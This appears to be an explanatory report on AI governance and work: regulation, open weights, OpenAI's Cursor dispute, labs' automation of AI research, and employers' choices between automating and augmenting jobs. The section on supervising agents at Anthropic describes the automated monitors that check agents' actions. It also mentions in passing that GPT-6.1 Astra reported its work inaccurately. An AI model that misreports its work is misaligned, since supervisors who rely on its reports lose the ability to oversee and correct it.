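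A company that signs the European Union's code of practice must give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the EU market. The AI Act's preamble says that its rules for these models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which may happen during training. The notice need not describe how the provider's staff use the model.

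In his November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for mandatory risk assessments that cover models used only inside the major labs. If a lab sent its assessment to a regulator, someone outside the lab would know how far ahead it was, though competitors and the public still would not.

### Weights that anyone can download

At the other extreme, a lab can publish a model's weights so that people can run it on their own computers. Meta did this with its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which left its leaders to decide model by model. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission to use it.

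Mistral, a French lab, combines the two approaches. In 2025 it sold access to Mistral Medium 3 without publishing the weights, then released the larger Mistral Large 3 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Mistral gave up control over how the larger model is used, but it can still earn money by running it for customers who don't want to run it themselves.

The strongest practical argument for openness is that a user with a copy of a model can keep using it without the developer's approval. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and Moonshot could not have switched off Cursor's copy. But UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* relays a CNBC report that Cursor told two congressional committees it would explore moving away from Chinese open models. The committees recommended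 banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. They attributed the models' spread to low cost, easy adaptation and performance close to that of the leading models, and found no American open model that could compete on price and quality.

Open models spread power unevenly because large ones need expensive computers to run. Mistral Large 3 has about 675 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need about 675 gigabytes of memory, more than eight processors with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Companies, universities and governments can afford machines with enough memory, but most individuals would have to rent them or use a smaller model.

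The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. Users can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot patch their copies or cut off their access. A lab that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later, so it has a reason to wait when it is seriously unsure about the danger. Waiting also deprives researchers and businesses of a model they would have put to good use.

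The danger an open model adds depends on how far it trails closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind on average. ChinaTalk more recently estimated that Chinese labs, which make many of the strongest open models, were six or seven months behind American labs. The two estimates cover different groups, so they do not show that the lag has grown. Both compare models that outsiders can test, and the lag behind the models leading labs use internally is probably longer.

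This lag also limits the value of Project Glasswing. If open models reached the general level of Mythos Preview six or seven months after its announcement, they did so in October or November 2026. Their cyber abilities may have lagged by more or less than that, but a defender who planned on several years for repairs would be taking a large risk.

### Cutting off a customer

Customers who rent a model have to consider what happens if the lab stops serving them. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop serving Cursor. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

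OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and refused to supply any future models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra.

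Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). The threat was therefore much less serious for Cursor than for a company with a single supplier. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor through their own OpenAI accounts, at OpenAI's standard prices.

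OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI could have acted for both the stated reason and the commercial one, and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more. Anthropic had faced a similar choice in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Cursor had 76 days, so a customer's protection can depend heavily on its contract.

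OpenAI never carried out the Cursor cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep supplying the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers all of the GPT-6 models, including Astra.

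OpenAI said the new agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI has not explained the protections in detail. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI did win better safeguards, its threat to leave gave it bargaining power that a complaint about the old contract might not have. Grok Build's users got Astra about three months after OpenAI first released it.

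## What AI companies choose to automate

The lab that builds a model makes it easier for employers either to automate a task or to augment the person who does it, depending on what it trains the model to do and how it designs and prices the product. The lab makes these decisions before the employer chooses.

### Training tasks and benchmarks

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a lab can score. A computer can check whether a program runs or a calculation is right, which is one reason models improved quickly at coding and mathematics. For most office work, a lab has to pay people to write tasks and mark the answers. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help teach its AI to build the spreadsheets that banks use to value companies. Junior bankers spend much of their time building these spreadsheets.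 By choosing this project, OpenAI brought the automation of that work closer, whether or not any bank had asked for it.

Tasks like these usually reward a model for finishing the work alone. Rewarding good collaboration would cost more, because every attempt would need a person, or a second model imitating one, and the lab would have to judge whether the collaboration improved the work. Even a lab with no preference between automation and augmentation may therefore build models that are better at working alone than with people.

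Benchmarks can have a similar influence, since research leaders use them to judge progress. OpenAI's main test of office work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other experts in the same field compare a model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

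The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%.

In the original test, the model gets all its instructions and files at the start and has one attempt, so it does not have to work out what a client wants, which can be a large part of a real job. The score therefore measures how well a model can stand in for the person who would have written the document. Measuring how much a model helps that person would require an experiment in which professionals did similar tasks with and without it.

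Patwardhan and colleagues do estimate how much time and money professionals could save by supervising a model. A simple version of the calculation supposes that a task takes a professional *H* hours alone. The professional tries the model first, spends *R* hours reviewing the result and redoes the task if the result is unusable. If the model succeeds with probability *w*, the expected time is

*R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

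With *H* = 7, *R* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.5, the task takes 5 hours instead of 7. If *w* rises to 0.9, it takes 2.2 hours, of which 1.5 are review, so the obvious way to save more time is to stop reviewing. A lab that improves a model only to help professionals can therefore also make it more tempting to leave them out of the work.

### Products and prices

The same model can be an assistant in one product and an agent in another. An assistant answers and then waits for the user, while an agent keeps working, opening files and running programs, until it finishes the job or gets stuck.

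In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, an agent it designed for programmers. It rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much was left to Claude's judgement, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat products and a single instruction in Claude Code.

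Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher even when both products used Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model, so its more frequent use of Anthropic's strongest models does not explain the gap. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people who already want to delegate a task may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the product's design from that of users' preferences.

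Pricing can also influence whether a company favours AI that helps workers or AI that replaces them. A company that charges per employee account loses revenue when its customer cuts staff, so it has some reason to make each employee more productive. A company that charges by the token earns more as the model does more work, however few people supervise it. Some sellers charge by result. Intercom, which makes customer service software, introduced a price of 99 cents for each enquiry that its AI resolved without help from the customer's staff.

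In Anthropic's data, the kinds of output that people delegated more also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. A company that charges by the token would therefore tend to get more revenue from delegated work, although that work also costs more to run. Customers may not respond much to price. In 2025 Anthropic found that a model's capabilities and the task's value influenced businesses' use of it more than cost did.

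### What automation does to the demand for labour

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard economic framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They describe production as a range of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Automating a task has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because people lose the task. Automation also makes production cheaper, which increases output and so raises demand for the work people still do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks that suit people, such as programming after computers arrived, also raise demand for labour.

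In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60% of tasks and total income is 100, so workers earn 60. If automation reduces their share of tasks to 50%, total income has to grow by 20% for workers to still earn 60. If new tasks bring their share back up to 55%, it has to grow by only about 9%.

Mediocre automation is the worst kind for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace people but hardly raises productivity. An example would be an automated phone menu that irritates callers and costs slightly less than staff. A lab that releases the first barely adequate model for a task may harm workers more than a lab that later makes the model excellent, because the later improvement raises productivity without taking the task from anyone.

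### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI builders, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass as human. Builders still like to measure machines against people because the goal is easy to understand. Businesses can put an imitation of a worker into an existing process without redesigning it. Governments often tax wages more heavily than capital, which makes a machine look cheaper than it is.

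Brynjolfsson is mainly concerned about power. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them, but keep it when they use the machine to do something new, because its owner still needs them. He also thinks imitating human work limits what society gains. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pots and tunics but no vaccines.

GDPval fits his description closely. It takes its tasks from existing occupations and compares models' output with a professional's work. A benchmark for work that nobody can do yet would be harder to write, because there would be no human answer to compare the output with.

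However, AI companies may simply be supplying what customers ask for. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reported that sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of use through its programming interface (API). Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic did not have to persuade them to automate these tasks. A lab that refused to serve such customers would probably lose them to a rival.

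The people who buy a tool and the people who work with it may want different things. When Anthropic asked Claude users what they hoped an AI economy would look like in ten years, over half wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. An employer paying for the API may care more about the wage bill than about which tasks its staff find tedious.

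In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb challenge the distinction between automation and augmentation, arguing that a technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. Satellite navigation automated the expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets, and let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. A developer who built it to help these new drivers would also have harmed the existing ones.

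David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on wages and employment in an occupation depends on whether it removes the more expert or the less expert tasks. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and wages fall. If it removes the simpler ones, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so wages rise and employment falls. They find both patterns in four decades of American data. Accounting clerks, for example, lost mostly routine tasks and became fewer but better paid, while inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and became more numerous but worse paid.

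In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson distinguish five kinds of technology: those that automate tasks, make labour more productive, make capital more productive, let novices do experts' work, or create new tasks for people. Only the last is unambiguously good for workers. Even a tool that makes each worker more productive can reduce employment if customers don't want much more of the product. They think the market will invest too little in technology that creates new tasks, partly because many AI developers are committed to building machines that match people at everything.

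These objections don't refute Brynjolfsson's account of the incentives, but they make his remedy look less simple. A lab that wants to complement workers has to know which workers it would help, which parts of their jobs its model would take over, and whether demand would grow. The people who build its models are unlikely to know much of this about 44 occupations.

### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed public record of whether people delegate to a lab's model or collaborate with it. Anthropic uses Claude to sort conversations into five types, then groups the types into automation and augmentation.

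| Type | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user asks for an edited email, then for a more casual version |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude develop a business plan together |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check a finished calculation |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks how a tax rule works |

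In Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, automation accounted for 43% of conversations in its consumer product, Claude.ai. By August 2025 the share had risen to about half, slightly more than augmentation. Anthropic found that automation was much more common among businesses, at 77% of API use.

The trend then reversed. For November 2025, Anthropic (2026) put automation in the consumer product at 45% and augmentation at 52%. In February 2026 augmentation rose slightly again, and automation fell sharply in the API. The fall in the API may not mean that businesses began to delegate less, because Claude Code had become a large part of that traffic. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests that Anthropic counts as separate tasks, and each request can look quite different from the whole job that somebody handed over.

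The June edition focuses on how much users leave to Claude's judgement, partly because chat transcripts reveal less about how people use AI now that agents are taking on longer jobs. It is therefore hard to tell from the index whether automation has grown overall since early 2025. The share of conversations that Anthropic calls automated has risen only slightly in the consumer product, but people have moved a lot of coding, the most common use, to an agent that does more of the work without them.

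A conversation doesn't show what the user does next. One person might spend an hour correcting a translation that Anthropic has counted as automated. Another might work through a long report with Claude, which counts as augmentation, and so finish work that had previously needed two people. Anthropic found that people doing tasks from better-paid occupations got more output from Claude and also took more turns, which it read as a sign of augmentation. These users were involved in the work, but the data don't cover their colleagues. People at 58 companies whom Anthropic interviewed for *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but less hiring.

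Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude. It decides what to measure and uses Claude to do the sorting. One of its main findings in June was that the people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, which is commercially useful to Anthropic. The finding may be correct, but it comes from about 9,700 regular Claude users, roughly 30% of whom had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey could not include people who had lost work to AI and never used Claude.

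### Automating AI research

A lab that automates its own research is both the builder and the employer, so it cannot attribute the choice to its customers. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said it might fail completely. More recently, the company said it was "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A target like this influences decisions years before the deadline, because research leaders have to choose training tasks and set aside chips for it now.

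Anthropic is also automating its AI research and development, and in September 2026 it published a prototype R&D Automation Index to measure how far this has gone. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

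Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, but people may still choose the problems, as when a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow and then checks the answer. The percentage is also a poor guide to how important the work was. Anthropic used Claude to help rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says there is no standard method, so another lab's 26% might mean something else.

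Outside evidence suggests that AI plays a large role in this research, but mostly as an assistant. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if theIMprovement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

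METR's estimate relies on a benchmark index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a road map.

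Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In April 2026, Redwood Research had already questioned a lower claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guessed that AI was speeding up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55.

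A large gain for individuals is nevertheless compatible with a modest one for the company. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a process *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the process (*p* = 0.55) 12 times faster (*k* = 12) makes the whole process about twice as fast. The staff could be right about the tasks they give to Claude while the remaining 45% of the process, such as waiting for experiments or checking code, keeps the overall speedup close to METR's estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become a constraint at Anthropic by the middle of the year.

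Companies can also understate the extent of automation. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration then under way. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate automation, since high figures help sell Claude and low ones attract less attention from regulators.

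### What remains for people to decide

Nobody at Anthropic had to approve the 26% figure. Company leaders decided to build the agents and pay for the computing, but the figure also resulted from many small decisions by researchers about what to hand over. Each researcher may have judged correctly that Claude could do a particular task, without considering how much of the company's research humans would still understand.

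*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents Anthropic's employees worked with interactively did six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. Junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and its hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and less on technical knowledge.

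People at Anthropic still supervise the agents, but they see only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

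In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the staff keep formal authority over this work, but their real authority depends on how often they know enough to disagree. A researcher can follow what one agent does, but a researcher supervising fifty has to rely mostly on the agents' own reports, which is a serious problem if a model reports its work inaccurately, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The people who train the agents and configure the monitors then have more influence over the research than its nominal supervisors.

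People still make the largest choices, including which problems to work on and how to divide the chips. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development to safety. For the research and development that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. According to Business Today, the company considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. But if automation speeds up work in proportion to the computing power it receives, this division will help determine whether safety research keeps up with the models.

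People also decide what counts as success when they write the rewards for the next model and choose the tests it has to pass. A lab could reserve these decisions for people even after a model could make them, and accept slower research. It would then need to know whether people were still deciding or only approving the model's choices. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore propose tracking human oversight alongside the extent of automation. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, which a lab could not learn from the percentage of tasks that AI leads.

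## How employers decide between automating and augmenting work

In a firm that buys access to another company's model, the person who plans automation may be a department head with no connection to an AI lab. A sensible way to decide what to automate starts with dividing a job into tasks, because AI rarely does all of them equally well.

A clerk who handles billing disputes reads the complaint, looks up the account, decides whether to give a refund, writes to the customer and sometimes calms down someone who is furious. A model might do the lookup well but struggle to calm the customer. A list of the clerk's tasks can also leave out work that isn't in any job description, such as spotting fraud while looking up accounts. A planner who hands the lookup to a model may lose that check.

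The planner then needs to know how often each task goes wrong and what a mistake costs. Many firms have never measured this for their own staff, so they have nothing to compare AI with. After that, the planner compares the options, tries the best one on real cases, decides who is responsible for mistakes, and sets a date to review the results again.

### A worked example

Suppose a dispute costs $40 to settle by hand, including the cost of the clerk's own mistakes. AI alone costs $4 but gets 10% of cases wrong, at $200 a failure. If a person also spends $10 worth of time checking each answer, only 2% go wrong. The expected cost of a case is

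AI + review + (failure rate × cost of a failure)

| | AI alone | AI with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model: fails 10% alone, 2% after review | 4 + 0.10 × 200 = $24 | 4 + 10 + 0.02 × 200 = $18 |
| Better model: fails 2% alone, 0.4% after review | 4 + 0.02 × 200 = $8 | 4 + 10 + 0.004 × 200 = $14.80 |

Review saves the firm money with the weaker model but not with the better one. The reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes in both cases, so a $10 check is worthwhile only if 0.8 × *p* × $200 is more than $10, where *p* is the AI's failure rate, which means *p* must be above 6.25%. A better model can therefore be enough to move a firm from augmentation to automation.

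The result is just as sensitive to the cost of a failure. If a failure cost $2,000 instead of $200, the better model would cost $44 a case without review and $22 with it. AI with review would then be the cheapest option, and AI alone would cost more than the clerk. Review would remain worthwhile until the model's failure rate fell to 0.625%.

A short trial cannot show that the failure rate is that low. If AI makes no mistakes in *n* cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A planner would need 48 cases without a mistake to be fairly sure the rate was below 6.25%, and 480 to be fairly sure it was below 0.625%.

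Reviewers may also check less carefully when they have too much to check. If the weaker model's reviewer caught only 40% of mistakes, reviewed work would cost 4 + 10 + 0.06 × 200 = $26 a case, $2 more than unreviewed work.

### What the sum leaves out

This calculation includes only the employer's costs, not the earnings that displaced workers lose. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs still earned about 25% less than expected some five years later. For someone on $60,000, that would be $15,000 a year.

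Junior staff lose training when AI takes the simple cases. With the better model, automation saves $6.80 a case compared with review. Checking a case might give a junior experience worth more than that over a career. But the junior can take that experience to another firm, so the employer has little reason to pay for it. If every firm reasons this way, they will later compete for experienced reviewers because none of them trained new ones.

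Taxes can also change the decision. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25% to 34%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. If $2 of the $10 spent on review is tax on the reviewer's pay, the tax raises the failure rate above which review is worthwhile from 5% to 6.25%. An employer whose AI fails in 5.5% of cases would then replace the reviewer only because of the tax.

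### Who takes each step

Surveys rarely ask who takes each of these steps. The table shows a common division of responsibility, and firms vary a lot.

| Step | Who usually decides | Who usually knows most |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim and the budget | Chief executive | Finance staff and department heads |
| Divide the job into tasks | Department head | The people who do the job |
| Measure mistakes and their cost | Department head | Workers, and staff who handle complaints |
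| Approve the tool | Technology office, with lawyers and security staff | Technical staff and the seller |
| Run the trial | Department head | Workers who take part |
| Decide who answers for mistakes | Senior managers | Lawyers, and the people who will do the checking |
| Review the results | Whoever set the aim | Workers, and technical staff who hold the usage records |

The people who do the job decide none of the steps, though they know the most about several of them. They may have considerable real authority if the department head asks them how the work is done, but very little if the head relies on a seller's demonstration.

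McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, published a survey in March 2025 that covered how organisations oversee the technology. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing its governance, and 17% said the board was. How much output staff checked varied widely. About 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said staff reviewed everything it produced before use, and a similar share said staff checked a fifth of it or less.

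Workers also make some of these decisions without telling anyone, so staff may regularly use AI for first drafts even at a firm that has made no decision about it. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from an MIT project, found that employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The sample was small, so these percentages are rough.

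### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about the computer-based tasks they did themselves. After considering how much they enjoyed a task and whether automation might threaten their job, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but for 17.1% of those in the arts, design and media.

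Workers most often welcomed automation because it would free time for more valuable work, a reason they gave in 69% of favourable responses. Their employers decide whether they can use the time that way. A clerk might want AI to look up accounts so that she can spend longer with difficult customers, but she might answer differently if she expected her employer to cut her hours.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate what AI could do, and asked both workers and experts how much human involvement each task needed, from none to continuous. The two groups agreed on only 26.9% of tasks. For another 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI.

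An employer could use these ratings to start with tasks that workers want to give up and AI can do. Investors do not seem to choose start-ups this way. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor, to the tasks, 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not particularly want to automate. The capability ratings date from early 2025, so AI can probably now do many tasks that the experts thought it could not. The workers' preferences may have changed too, since some had little idea what AI agents could do.

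### An order to double output

Some employers leave workers less choice. Shopify's chief executive told staff in April 2025 to show that AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone for it, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on unusually good records of what happened after the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

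The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise was a general trend at the company, so He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use was associated with 1.46 times as much output.

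Output barely changed when the order was issued. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and continued to grow as they used it more. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. The size of AI's effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. Some other methods of estimating the effect gave much smaller figures. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which makes it a favourable case for finding gains.

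The order was meant to help engineers write code, but it also led the company to automate much of its code review. It set no target for review, yet human work changed most there. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

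He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure would not reveal defects that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, not counting other tools or the engineers' time.

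In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said that more pull requests needed review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### From code to products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the later stages of software development. They combined public records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, partly because many developers who appear not to use AI now might be using it privately.

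Using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

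[(*x*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

where *x* is the amount of code and *h* is the human work that follows, both starting at 1. If *x* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. An employer in this position would gain more from speeding up review and testing than from buying a better coding tool.

Demirer and colleagues could not observe most software that companies write for their own use, and they had only indirect measures of quality. Their figures do show that a manager who counts commits will greatly overestimate the gain from AI coding tools, although a 30% rise in releases could still pay for the tools many times over.

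*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey, which had 1,719 respondents. Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year before.

Respondents also overestimated job cuts. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. These figures are individuals' unaudited estimates, and roughly 70% of those describing their own use of AI were executives or senior managers. More junior respondents were more likely to report strain from AI, such as pressure to take on more work.

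About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. This does not establish that redesign caused the profit, because successful firms may have more money to spend on it. McKinsey also has an interest in the finding, since it sells advice on such redesigns. The finding is nevertheless consistent with the evidence from software, where speeding up one stage of work achieved little until the later stages changed.

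### Klarna and Block

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

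Nobody outside Klarna checked these figures. The company could count the conversations, but for the 700 agents it converted the amount of work into an equivalent number of agents rather than counting people who had left. The $40 million was a forecast. Repeat enquiries are a reasonable measure of failure, but they also fall when customers give up.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, although some accounts called the change a reversal, and by November 2025 it claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 agents. In terms of the worked example, Klarna seems to have underestimated the cost of some failures and then added people for those cases, while AI still handled most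 of the others.

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the American payments company Block, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Block's shares rose more than 20% afterwards.

Neither Block's announcement nor investors' approval, reflected in the share price, was evidence that AI could do the work of the 4,000 people who were leaving. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had hired too many during the pandemic, so it might have made some of the cuts without AI. The claim about AI would be easier to believe if, a year or two later, Block had not rehired for the same jobs or given the work to contractors, and its customers had not noticed a decline.

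### Where workers have a formal say

In Germany, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform. This covers a lot of AI software, because most of it records what its users do. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer must also inform the council about plans to use AI, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess the system.

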